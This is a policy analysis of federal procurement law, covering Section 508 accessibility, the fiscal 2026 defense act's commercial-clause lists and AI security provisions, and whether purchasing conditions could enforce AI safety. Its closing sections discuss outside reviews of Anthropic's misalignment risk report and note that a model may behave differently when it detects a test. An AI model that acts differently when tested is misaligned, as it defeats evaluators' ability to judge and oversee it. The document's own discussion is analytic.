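The template is not always voluntary in practice. GAO, which also decides disputes over contract awards, described one solicitation in its decision B-292995.2 that required vendors to return a completed template with their quotations. The 2001 paperwork estimate did not count the time companies spend completing the template because the FAR does not require it. Section 508 also applies to off-the-shelf products. In another bid-protest decision, GAO noted that the accessibility standards applied to a Social Security Administration order for about 1,470 hearing recorders built from off-the-shelf hardware and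 software.

A company has an interest in describing its own product favorably. In the 2025 assessment, agencies told GSA that vendors' reports were inconsistent or unreliable. An agency that doubts a report has to test the product itself, so different agencies may test the same program. GSA has built a trial version of a shared repository for the reports, which should reduce that duplication.

Agencies ask for accessibility more often than they check that they received it. In the same assessment, 48 percent said that they almost always put all the applicable requirements in their solicitations, but only 30 percent almost always verify what the vendor delivers, and 27 percent rarely or never do. A vendor that exaggerates its product's accessibility therefore has a good chance of being paid before anyone notices.

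One reason is a lack of staff. Of the 60 agencies that reported, 35 had only a part-time manager for accessibility, who spent an average of about nine hours a week on it. Another 8 had no manager.

### The 2017 update

The Access Board replaced its original standards in January 2017, and the new ones took effect a year later. For websites and other digital content, it adopted the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0, which the World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body, had published in 2008. The Board also brought its standards closer to European ones. A company can therefore design a product once for several markets, instead of making a special version for US agencies.

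Technology that met the original standards did not have to meet the new ones unless someone altered it after January 18, 2018. Without this exemption, agencies would have had to rebuild or replace products that were lawful when they bought them.

The statute gave the Council six months to update the FAR, but the Council took more than four and a half years, issuing the final rule in August 2021. By then the web consortium had published a newer version of its guidelines. Congress's order and fixed deadline ensured that the standards entered the FAR, but did not keep the FAR up to date.

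The March 2020 proposal repeats the Access Board's estimate that the new standards would cost agencies $79 million a year on the technology they buy. The benefits that the Board could express in money, such as employees' higher productivity and fewer phone calls to agencies, came to only $33 million a year. But the Board did not estimate a dollar value for benefits such as independent living and equal treatment, which are the law's main purpose.

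### Complaints and lawsuits

A person with a disability who cannot use an agency's technology can complain to that agency, which must handle the complaint under its existing procedures for disability discrimination. The person can also sue the agency. The company that sold the product is not a party to either proceeding. If the product does not meet what the company promised in the contract, the agency has to pursue the company separately.

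It was once unclear whether federal employees could sue. Joseph Orozco, a blind employee of the FBI, complained that he could not use some of the bureau's software. A district judge dismissed his lawsuit because Section 508 borrows its remedies from another section of the Rehabilitation Act. That section allows suits over programs that receive or distribute federal funds, and the judge found that the FBI did neither as Orozco's employer.

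In *Orozco v. Garland* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision. Section 508 makes the borrowed remedies available to "any individual with a disability filing a complaint". The court concluded that this includes employees who have first complained to their agency, because otherwise Congress would have promised employees a remedy they could never use.

An employee who wins probably can't recover damages, because the Supreme Court held in *Lane v. Peña* (1996) that the remedies Section 508 borrows did not include damages in a similar claim against the government. A court could still order the agency to fix the problem and pay the employee's legal fees. That may help the employee considerably, but it costs the software company nothing unless the agency enforces its contract or buys elsewhere.

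GSA's 2025 assessment counted only 136 complaints in a year, at 15 of the 60 agencies, and 81 of them were at a single agency. Nine agencies did not track complaints. The low count is weak evidence that the technology is accessible, because an employee may ask a colleague for help instead of accusing their employer of discrimination.

### The two-year forecast against the record

Regulators soon had to give up their forecast that almost all products would comply within two years, and they postponed the end of the micro-purchase exception from January 2003 to April 2005. Nearly 25 years after the forecast, agencies still report many products that do not fully conform.

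The best recent figures come from the assessments that Congress has required GSA to publish each year under a December 2022 law. For the 2025 edition, the Office of Management and Budget sent agencies a questionnaire in April 2025 and collected answers until September. GSA received responses from 60 agencies and 152 of their components. Another 43 agencies did not respond, including the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the government's personnel policy. The 60 agencies reported these results:

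| Technology | Number agencies estimate they have | Share tested in the past year | Share of tested items that fully conform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 1,675,226 | 37% | 72% |
| Intranet pages | 4,701 | 53% | 65% |
| Electronic documents | 4,602,276 | 25% | 38% |
| Hardware | 1,762,155 | 4% | 83% |
| Software | 47,104 | 5% | 47% |

Hardware and software are the best test of the 2001 forecast, because agencies write most of their web pages and documents themselves or hire someone to do it. Fewer than half of the software products that agencies tested fully conformed. Hardware did much better, but agencies had tested only 4 percent of it.

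According to the last two columns, agencies have tested about 5 percent of their software, and 47 percent of that fully conforms, so they have confirmed full conformance for only about 2 percent of their software. The untested software could be better or worse than the tested sample, because agencies may test the products they already suspect or the ones whose vendors cooperate.

"Fully conform" is also a demanding measure, because a program with one unlabeled icon fails just like a program that a blind person can't use at all. The standards have also changed since 2001, so some products that fail today might have passed then. These points make the forecast look somewhat less wrong, but the regulators' postponement shows that it was too optimistic.

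GSA did not independently check the answers. Some of the figures are hard to believe, such as a total of 4,701 intranet pages from agencies with almost 1.7 million public ones. In the data on the most-viewed pages and documents, GSA counted blank entries as passes, which could make the results look better than they were.

Agencies' overall conformance score, an average of 1.96 out of 5, has the opposite problem. An agency that does not track its software testing gets a zero for software, as does an agency that tested its software and found that none of it fully conformed. Because the score combines inaccessible technology with missing information, it does not show that 61 percent of government technology is inaccessible.

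Self-reported data are most credible when agencies admit failings. An agency has little reason to falsely report that it doesn't test its software or verify what vendors deliver, so if those answers are wrong, they probably understate the problem. An agency's claim that most of the technology it tested conforms deserves more caution.

Comparisons between years are also unreliable. For 2024, MeriTalk's *GSA Federal Agencies Lag on Online Accessibility* reported that a third or less of agencies' most-viewed technology fully conformed. The 2025 figures range from 37 percent for public web pages and documents to 45 percent for videos. GSA warns against treating the increase as progress, because fewer agencies responded and fewer reported lacking the resources to test. The U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) reports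 that agencies' purchasing practices have improved but that the government "continues to fall short" of its legal obligations.

Better procedures have not reliably produced more accessible technology. In 2024, agencies' scores for the maturity of their accessibility programs rose while conformance fell, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment*. In 2025, GSA found no meaningful correlation between agencies' purchasing scores and how much of their tested technology conformed. The 2025 result is weaker evidence against using procurement than it seems, because only two of the nine equally weighted parts of the conformance score cover hardware and software, while the rest cover web pages, documents and videos.

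Eight agencies reported 979 current Section 508 exceptions for buying the product that "best meets" the standards, compared with 45 for undue burden and 34 for fundamental alteration. Agencies that document their exceptions therefore usually report that no fully conforming product was commercially available, and seldom argue that accessibility would cost too much.

The true number of such purchases is probably much higher. About half of the agencies don't track these exceptions. If untested software failed as often as tested software, roughly 25,000 of the agencies' programs would not fully conform. Some of those would be old programs or ones that agencies wrote themselves, but 979 exceptions seem too few to account for the rest. About two-thirds of agencies also said they do not prepare plans for giving people the information in another way, although the FAR requires them to provide that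 alternative.

### Did Section 508 change products sold to everyone?

In 2001 regulators predicted that accessible technology "may spill over to the rest of society", and they repeated the prediction in 2020. This is plausible because maintaining one version of a product usually costs a software company less than making a separate one for the government. If the company adds keyboard controls to win a federal order, its other customers get them too.

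Nobody appears to have measured whether this happened. Regulators estimated that the standards affected about 17,550 contractors in 2001 and 22,809 in 2018, but neither figure shows how many changed a product. Many products have become more accessible since 2001, but companies were also responding to lawsuits under other disability laws, European requirements and the needs of private customers. Because shared standards make it easier to design one product for every market, it is harder to tell which customer or regulator caused the change.

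The conformance reports are clearer evidence that Section 508 has had a wider effect. Industry and GSA developed the template for Section 508, and many universities and state governments now ask vendors for a completed copy when they buy software. Federal procurement therefore helped create a common way for companies to disclose how accessible their products are, although other buyers have the same difficulty as federal agencies in judging whether the reports are accurate.

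## Defense purchases since December 2025 and the first AI provisions

The Defense Department follows both the FAR and its own rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). A statute, 10 U.S.C. 3452, governs which defense-only requirements apply to commercial purchases. Congress rewrote that statute in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025.

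The same act orders the department to set security requirements for companies that supply its AI systems. Those requirements might bind sellers of commercial models, but Congress left most of that decision to the department.

### From a list of exemptions to a list of permissions

Until December 2025, the defense statute worked much like the government-wide exemption. The DFARS listed defense-only laws that did not apply to commercial purchases, and a new law went on the list unless the under secretary in charge of acquisition determined in writing that it should still apply. In November 2024, the Defense Department exempted commercial purchases from more laws and clauses in a rule published in the Federal Register as *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024).

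Section 1821 of the new act reversed what the list covers. The U.S. Code's *Relationship of other provisions of law to procurement of commercial products* now requires the DFARS to list the "defense-unique contract clause requirements" that "may be applied" to commercial contracts, with similar separate lists for commercial subcontracts and off-the-shelf (COTS) items.

The new lists contain clauses, while the old ones mainly covered laws. A law that only governs what the department may buy needs no clause, so leaving it off the new lists does not exempt any purchase from it. The lists also cover clauses based only on an executive order or acquisition policy, so the department can't avoid the lists by imposing a standard term as policy.

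Congress also dropped the written determination. An earlier Senate bill, the FORGED Act, would have kept it. Under that bill, a requirement enacted after October 13, 1994 could join the list only if the under secretary found in writing that applying it was in the department's best interest, according to *Modifications to Relationship of Other Provisions of Law to Procurement*, an unsigned analysis. Under the final text, the department can add a clause or leave one off without giving reasons.

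| | Government-wide laws (41 U.S.C. 1906) | Defense-only clauses (10 U.S.C. 3452, as rewritten) |
|---|---|---|
| What the list contains | Laws that do not apply | Clauses that may apply |
| If officials do nothing about a new law | It applies until someone petitions | Its clause stays off the list |
| Written finding needed to apply it | Yes, unless an exception fits | No |
| Effect of penalties in the law | The law applies | No special effect |
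| Effect of an override clause | The law applies | The department must list the clause |

Inaction now favors the seller of a commercial product in defense purchases, while in government-wide purchases it favors the requirement.

The new text does not expressly forbid the department from putting an unlisted clause in a commercial prime contract. The words "may be applied" imply that prohibition, since a list of permitted clauses would otherwise be pointless, but Congress spelled it out only for subcontracts.

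### The clauses that the department must list

Subsection (e) limits the department's discretion. The lists for commercial contracts and subcontracts must include any clause that implements one of these:

- **Chapter 385 of title 10**, which contains defense sourcing rules, such as a preference for American food and clothing and limits on magnets from certain countries.
- **Section 5949 of the defense act for fiscal year 2023**, which will restrict federal purchases of electronics containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers from December 2027.
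- **Section 805 of the defense act for fiscal year 2024**, which restricts the department's dealings with companies on its list of Chinese military companies.
- **Any statute with an override clause**, worded much as the government-wide exception requires.

The three named laws deal mostly with where goods come from or who makes them. None sets a standard for how a product performs or how carefully its maker develops it. An AI safety law would therefore need an override clause to guarantee a place on the lists, and the clause would have to name section 3452. Citing section 1906 would not be enough for a defense-only law.

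Even with an override clause, a seller of an unmodified, off-the-shelf product could argue that the department remained free to exempt it, because subsection (e) does not mention the COTS list. The department could reply that every COTS item is also a commercial product, so the general list covers it. The argument would seldom matter for a model that its developer hosts, because services cannot be COTS items, but it could matter for a standard model that the department downloads and runs on its own computers.

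Even when Congress guarantees a law a place on the list, a clause must also be written to put there, as the ban on Chinese military companies shows. In June 2026, Defense Pricing, Contracting, and Acquisition Policy revised the DFARS text on prohibited sources to implement part of section 805. Weeks later, in July, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) revised the rules again. It told contracting officers not to apply the definition of a Chinese military company to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen series and other AI models, on the basis of its place on the department's list of those companies.

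### How Section 889 still reaches defense contracts

The DFARS lists do not cover government-wide laws. Under section 3452(a), such a law does not apply to the Defense Department's commercial purchases if the FAR Council has properly listed it as inapplicable to commercial purchases. Section 889 is not on the Council's lists, so its FAR clauses apply to a commercial router whether the Army or the Department of Agriculture buys it.

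Who decides whether a procurement law covers commercial purchases depends on which agencies the law binds. Congress passed both Section 889 and the Kaspersky ban in annual defense acts, but both apply beyond the Defense Department. If Congress put an AI safety condition for all agencies in next year's defense act, the FAR Council would have to decide whether it covered commercial purchases, unless the law contained penalties or an override clause. If Congress addressed the condition only to the Secretary of Defense, the Defense Department would decide.

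Section 5949 doesn't fit this division neatly. It restricts purchases by the whole government, but Congress included it among the laws whose clauses must appear on the defense lists. The simplest explanation is that Congress wanted to leave no doubt about the chip ban.

### The new limit on subcontract clauses

Section 1824 of the act added the express prohibition that section 3452 lacks. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on required flowdown of contract clauses to subcontractors providing commercial products* (2025), now 10 U.S.C. 3459, bars the Secretary from requiring a clause in a commercial subcontract unless the clause is on the lists or applies through subsection (e).

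Congress defined "subcontract" to include a transfer of commercial products or services between a contractor's own divisions, subsidiaries or affiliates. This matters for AI companies because some developers sell to the government through a separate subsidiary. OpenAI Public Sector LLC, for example, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the department in June 2025. If such a subsidiary signs an ordinary commercial contract and gets the model from its parent, that transfer is a subcontract. The subsidiary may then have to pass down to its parent a clause about how the parent protects the model, but the department can require this only if the clause is listed.

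The definition leaves out agreements for supplies that a company uses across many contracts and cannot trace to any one of them. An aircraft manufacturer's chatbot subscription for all its engineers is probably such an agreement. The Secretary may apply clauses to such agreements only through subsection (e), so adding an AI clause to the ordinary lists would not affect them.

Section 3459's limit on subcontracts begins only when the department publishes the new lists in the DFARS, so the department can postpone it by not publishing them. The limit on other supply agreements has no such delay.

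The wording is also broader than its apparent purpose. It forbids requiring "a clause" that is not on the lists, but the lists contain only defense-unique clauses. Read literally, it could stop the department from requiring the government-wide clause that passes Part A of Section 889 down to commercial suppliers. Congress probably did not intend that, because section 3452(a) leaves government-wide laws to the FAR, and the FAR requires that flow-down. Still, a supplier that wants to resist a FAR clause has a new argument.

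### What section 1513 asks of AI companies

Section 1513 orders the Secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems that the department acquires. The text reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the framework to cover insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). Because the framework concerns security, a company could comply fully and still sell a model that behaves dangerously.

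The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems. The framework must give priority to the models that would most interest sophisticated attackers, and its highest tier must offer protection similar to what national security systems have. Covered technology includes a model's weights (the numbers produced in training that largely determine its behavior), its source code, its training data and the methods used to develop it.

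These requirements could affect a developer's whole business, because a developer often serves the department and the public from the same weights and can't protect those weights from theft for only one of them. In this respect section 1513 resembles Part B of Section 889 more than a product ban.

Congress anticipated the objection that the rules would slow the companies down, so it required the Secretary to tailor them narrowly to each company's work and to weigh the harm of delaying AI development against the reduction in risk. The Secretary must also draw on existing frameworks as far as possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's system for checking contractors' data security.

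### Would its requirements reach a commercial model?

Section 1513 requires the Secretary to "amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or take other similar action," to make covered entities follow the framework. The section applies only to the Defense Department, so the FAR Council has no role. Section 1513 does not refer to section 3452, and section 3452(e) does not list section 1513. The department may therefore add an AI security clause to its commercial lists, but section 3452 does not require it to.

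There is a good argument that section 1513 itself obliges the department to cover commercial contracts. The Secretary "shall" impose the requirements on covered entities, and Congress made no exception for companies that sell commercial products. It also told the Secretary to weigh the risks of "using commercial software". The leading AI models are commercial, so a clause that excluded commercial contracts would miss many of the systems the framework is supposed to prioritize.

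The opposing argument starts with subsection (e). There, Congress named three older laws whose clauses must appear on the lists but did not add section 1513, which it wrote for the same act. Courts often give weight to such an omission.

The two provisions can be reconciled, since the department is free to list the clause and may need to do so to carry out section 1513. But it would be hard to force the department to list it, because section 1513 sets no deadline for the requirements and "other similar action" lets the Secretary choose the method. The department might refuse to host a model on its own networks until the developer met the security standard. That condition would govern the department's own conduct, much like an accessibility specification under Section 508, and would not necessarily need a listed clause.

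The definition of a covered entity also extends beyond procurement contracts to any company with a "contract or other agreement" under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI for the department. That would include an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that the department often uses for prototypes and that is largely exempt from the FAR and DFARS. OpenAI's 2025 award was an other transaction. The commercial lists govern contracts for commercial products and services, so they do not limit what the department puts in an other transaction.

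Suppose the Army wants a commercially available model to answer questions about maintenance manuals. How section 1513 would reach the model's developer depends on the way the Army gets it:

| How the Army gets the model | Is the developer a covered entity? | How the requirements could reach the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts it under a commercial contract | Yes | A clause on the prime-contract list |
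| The developer's subsidiary signs the commercial contract and the parent supplies the model | Only the subsidiary clearly is | A clause on the subcontract list |
| A cloud company signs the contract and hosts the model | Probably not | A clause on the subcontract list |
| The developer hosts it under an other transaction | Yes | A term in the agreement, whatever the lists contain |
| An Army contractor uses its companywide subscription | Probably not | Probably no way without an override clause |

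A sixth possibility is harder to classify. If the Army bought a finished copy of a model and ran it on its own computers, the developer might say that it had finished development before the sale and was hosting nothing under the contract. The Army would reply that supplying the model is part of deploying it, and Section 1513 does not define deployment.

A developer working under an other transaction could therefore face stricter security terms than a competitor selling the same service under a commercial contract. This is odd because the department often uses other transactions to attract companies that dislike procurement rules.

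The commercial lists matter more than they might seem to, partly because the Department of Defense treats more things as commercial than other agencies do. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, which revised its commercial rules, lets contracting officers treat supplies and services from a "nontraditional defense contractor" as commercial even if they don't meet the usual definition. An AI company that qualified could receive commercial terms for a model it had adapted to military work.

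Second, under a new convention in the DFARS, a clause applies to commercial purchases only if the instruction for using it mentions them, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. Regulators applied the Kaspersky ban to commercial contracts although Congress had not mentioned them. To do the same through the DFARS now, regulators would have to mention commercial purchases in the clause's instruction.

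If the department builds the AI requirements on CMMC, CMMC's exceptions may also apply to them. According to the law firm Miles & Stockbridge, contracting officers generally include the CMMC clauses in all defense solicitations except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) items. A downloaded, unmodified model could fall under that exception.

### The DeepSeek ban and the assessment guidelines

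Section 1532 bars the department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its backer High Flyer, along with other covered AI from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for research, training, evaluation and certain national security work.

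This ban reaches commercial purchases more easily than section 1513 because its main prohibition applies to the department itself. An Army office may not buy a DeepSeek subscription, whatever its terms. But the department may need sellers' help to identify DeepSeek models inside other products. DeepSeek has released its models' weights for anyone to use, so an American company could build one into a product with an English name. The Army might not recognize it, just as it might not recognize a Dahua camera sold under another brand. Before the department could require commercial subcontractors to disclose such a model, the disclosure clause would have to be on the lists.

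Section 1533 also puts its main duties on the department, but it sets up an assessment process instead of a ban. The department must create a team to develop a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and guidelines for evaluating models it might buy. The framework covers performance, testing, development documentation, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI.

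Guidelines of this kind could influence purchases even without a contract clause, because officials can use them to write specifications and compare offers. They would then work like Section 508 and share its weakness, since a standard helps only if the department tests products against it. The rewritten FAR also limits demands for technical information, which would make it hard for the department to get development documentation that a company does not normally give its customers.

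*The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), points out that Congress set no minimum level of performance and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. It also questions the scope of the mandatory assessments, which cover systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and exclude those used only for research and testing. A powerful model available to 50 analysts could be exempt from mandatory assessment, even though its mistakes might matter more than those of a widely used writing assistant.

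The timetable is slow compared with AI development. The framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments in January 2028, by which time developers will have replaced most of today's models.

| | Section 1513 | Section 1532 | Section 1533 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it orders | Security requirements for AI suppliers | A ban on DeepSeek and other covered AI | A framework and guidelines for assessing models |
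| Who must act or comply | The department, then its suppliers | Mainly the department | The department |
| Does its main duty depend on a listed clause? | Usually, for commercial contracts | No | No |
| Main deadline | None for the requirements | Not tied to a new framework | June 2027 for the framework |

The act's intelligence provisions use language closer to that of AI safety. The Congressional Research Service reports that section 6603 calls for policies on testing common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies, with standards for evaluating safety, transparency, trustworthiness and other qualities. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. The summaries of these two sections don't describe any duties for companies.

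### Where the new lists stand

The department does not appear to have published the lists by December 2026, a year after Congress ordered them. In June 2026, Wiley wrote in *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* (2026) that the rule changes needed to put section 1821 into effect were still pending. The Department of Defense's July 2026 copy of the codified DFARS still contained a section on clauses that do not apply to COTS purchases, the kind of list Congress had abolished.

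The department already has something rather like the new lists. It issued its deviation on commercial buying on December 18, 2025, the day the act became law, as part of the wider rewrite of the FAR and DFARS. Contracting officers have had to use the deviation since February 1, 2026. Its tables list 15 provisions for commercial solicitations and 32 clauses for commercial contracts, and cite a specific law or policy as the source of most of them. Another table has nearly 70 entries for particular kinds of purchase, such as working dogs and ship engines. Contracting officers may add other FAR or DFARS clauses only if those rulebooks require them or the clauses match customary commercial practice.

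These tables are probably not the lists that trigger the limit on subcontract clauses, though a contractor could argue that they are. The deviation's covering memo cites two executive orders and White House guidance on the FAR rewrite, but not section 1821. The tables lack the separation between prime contracts and subcontracts that the statute requires. They include several domestic sourcing clauses, but no entry for section 805 or section 5949. The Department of Defense's index of the deviations, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, showed no newer version of the commercial part as of April 2026.

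In July 2026 the department revised its rules on negotiated contracts to carry out several other provisions of the act, including one that exempts nontraditional contractors from some demands for pricing data. This suggests that the lists are missing more because they are a low priority than because the department lacks the means to produce them.

None of the tables contains an AI clause. They do contain the main CMMC clause, whose listed source is the department's own cyber standards, not a statute. This is a useful precedent for section 1513 because it shows that the department is willing to impose a security requirement on commercial sellers.

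### What happened to the AI framework

Congress gave the department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to report to congressional committees on its progress with section 1513. The department didn't have to publish the report, and no public version seems to exist, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the deadline. There also seems to be no published framework or proposed clause.

The AI requirements may take years to arrive. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC began with a provision in the defense act for fiscal year 2020 and took until autumn 2025 to finalize. If the AI requirements took as long, they would arrive in late 2031.

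The department's leaders have also shown more interest in buying AI quickly. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors quickly. That review was due in early October 2026, eight months before the section 1533 framework, so the department may decide how to buy models before it has settled how to assess them.

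The department may still apply the security requirements to commercial models, since officials who want to use AI widely also have reason to worry that an adversary will steal or tamper with it. But section 1513 lets them weigh security against speed, and they have been open about valuing speed more.

### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress could next settle the question in the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the bill by its Senate number, S. 4784, and there is no sign that it had become law by early December.

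The House text began with drafts from subcommittees in May. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarizes two proposals that bear on buying AI:

- Section 1512 would create a framework for bringing AI models onto the department's shared platforms quickly. It would cover security and governance as well as speed.
- Section 1501 would create a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, including those that arise during procurement.

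Basumallik and colleagues add that the House and Senate versions of the bill include provisions on using AI agents at scale and on promoting competition in AI procurement. They also note that the bill could be used for another attempt to override state AI laws, after Congress dropped an earlier attempt from the previous year's bill.

As summarized, these proposals mostly govern how the department manages AI and do not set safety conditions for the companies that sell it. The incident program comes closest to doing so, because the developer will often be the first to learn that a model has a serious flaw. The department would need a clause to have developers report such flaws under commercial contracts. Unless the final act refers to section 3452 and overrides it, the department could leave that clause off its lists.

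## Whether these precedents carry over to AI safety conditions

Some advocates want the government to use its purchases to make AI developers more careful. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, pressed for section 1513, which requires the Defense Department to set security standards for its AI suppliers. ARI argues that such requirements "create market incentives" for sellers to build in security and guard against model theft. The public could benefit too, since it often uses models with the same weights as the government's.

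A purchasing condition also has a political advantage, since it might become law through the annual defense act in a year when a general AI safety statute could not pass. Basumallik and colleagues call the act one of the few bills that Congress must pass each year, and point out that lawmakers have long used it for wider aims. The Nunn-Lugar program, one of the most successful efforts to stop the spread of weapons, began as a proposed amendment to it.

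The Kaspersky ban, Section 889 and Section 508 show that federal law can attach conditions to ordinary commercial products. To conclude that an AI safety condition would also work, one needs four premises:

1. An unsafe model is no safer because the public can buy it too.
2. Someone can check whether the seller meets the condition.
3. If a seller fails or refuses, the agency can buy a suitable model elsewhere.
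4. The executive branch will enforce the condition.

All four were roughly true of Kaspersky's antivirus software.

### Does public sale make a model safer?

Suppose the tax service wants a model to answer its employees' questions about tax rules, and the developer sells the same model to the public. Millions of customers would notice if it kept getting simple sums wrong, so its popularity is some evidence that it is useful. Customers are much less likely to notice that it behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, or that the developer guards its weights badly. What regulators wrote about Kaspersky applies equally well to hidden faults like these in AI.

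The Kaspersky ban protected the agencies that followed it, because removing the software removed the risk from their own computers. An AI safety condition can do the same if the risk is that a model will leak taxpayers' records or put flaws into the agency's code. But if the risk is that a model will help someone outside the agency design a biological weapon, refusing to buy it reduces that risk only by putting pressure on the developer, much as Part B of Section 889 puts pressure on companies that use Huawei routers.

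This would make a written determination harder to justify. The FAR Council would have to argue that the government has an interest in how the developer treats the rest of the world, instead of repeating that the purchase exposes the government to an unacceptable risk. Officials who disliked the condition could easily reject that argument.

### Three things an agency might check

| | Who made it? | Does it meet a published standard? | Does the developer test for and manage risk adequately? |
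|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Kaspersky ban | Section 508 | None |
| What settles the answer | Records of ownership and supply | A test of the product | Judgment about evidence that the developer mostly holds |
| What can make the answer out of date | A new owner or component | A new version | A more capable model, or new evidence about the old one |

Who made a product is a matter of fact, even when it is hard to find out. Congress has already written a test of this kind for AI in the DeepSeek ban, though applying it takes more work than looking for Kaspersky code. According to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a law firm analysis, the ban extends to AI from any entity that DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, owns, funds or supports, and from companies on certain US government lists. A seller may therefore have to trace investors as well as software, but an investigator with the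 right records could determine whether the ban covers a product.

With a published standard, the agency can test the product itself, as it can under Section 508 by checking whether images have descriptions. AI evaluators can similarly count how often a model helps with a list of dangerous requests, and a contract could set a maximum. The result is less reliable than an accessibility test because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of the company's own assessment.

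Judging whether a developer manages risk adequately is a different sort of problem, because there is no agreed standard for "adequate" and most of the evidence is inside the company.

### What outside assessors learned about one developer

Anthropic's August 2026 report is a good test because few developers have explained their reasoning at such length. It is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It covers the dangers of misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons.

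Anthropic's argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims, most of them about probability. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It says that two of these four lines of evidence make such a misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". An assessor can't look up how strong each line of evidence is or how far they overlap, and has to judge both.

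In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

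Whether Anthropic would have met a procurement condition therefore depends on how Congress worded it. METR's best guess would support a pass if the condition required only that the risk of catastrophe be low, but the same review would count heavily against the company if the developer's safeguards had to be what kept the risk low. A pass under the first wording would also be a poor guide to future risk, because it would rest on limits in the models' abilities that developers are trying to remove.

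The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR then got much wider access for its work on automated research, but the result was still not clear-cut. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A contract that depended on that threshold would have led to a dispute.

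Wider access also created a secrecy problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A contracting officer who read the public version would have to trust METR's account of much of that evidence. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, which left both METR's and Anthropic's researchers uncertain.

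Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not act as a regulator. It has about 35 employees, some with close social ties to AI companies, and it accepts free use of the companies' models for research, though no cash. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. Before the August report, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is some evidence that METR is not too close to the company. METR's lack of authority is a more serious weakness, because a company can stop inviting assessors whose findings it dislikes.

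Congress could fix that by giving a government assessor a legal right of access, more staff and strict rules on conflicts of interest, but the meaning of the evidence would still be uncertain. For now, outside assessment is much better at exposing weak arguments and poor monitoring than at producing a pass-or-fail result that a contract could depend on. An agency can easily verify that an assessment took place and that the developer let the assessors publish, but it would have more trouble verifying that the developer deserved to pass.

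### Published safety frameworks as an easier test

Two state laws impose safety requirements without making officials decide what is adequate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish one too. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

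Suppose the IRS could buy models only from developers that comply with SB 53. Its contracting officer could check in a few minutes that a developer had published a framework. It would be harder to establish whether the developer follows the framework, but that is a narrower question than whether the developer is safe. For example, if the framework commits the developer to test before each release whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, the developer's employees would know whether it ran the test.

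Developers covered by the state laws already have these duties, so a federal condition would mainly add another way to enforce them. A company that falsely told an agency it followed its own framework could be sued under the False Claims Act, including by an employee. But without access to the company, the agency would learn little about compliance on its own. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If those audits work, a federal agency could ask for the results instead of hiring its own experts.

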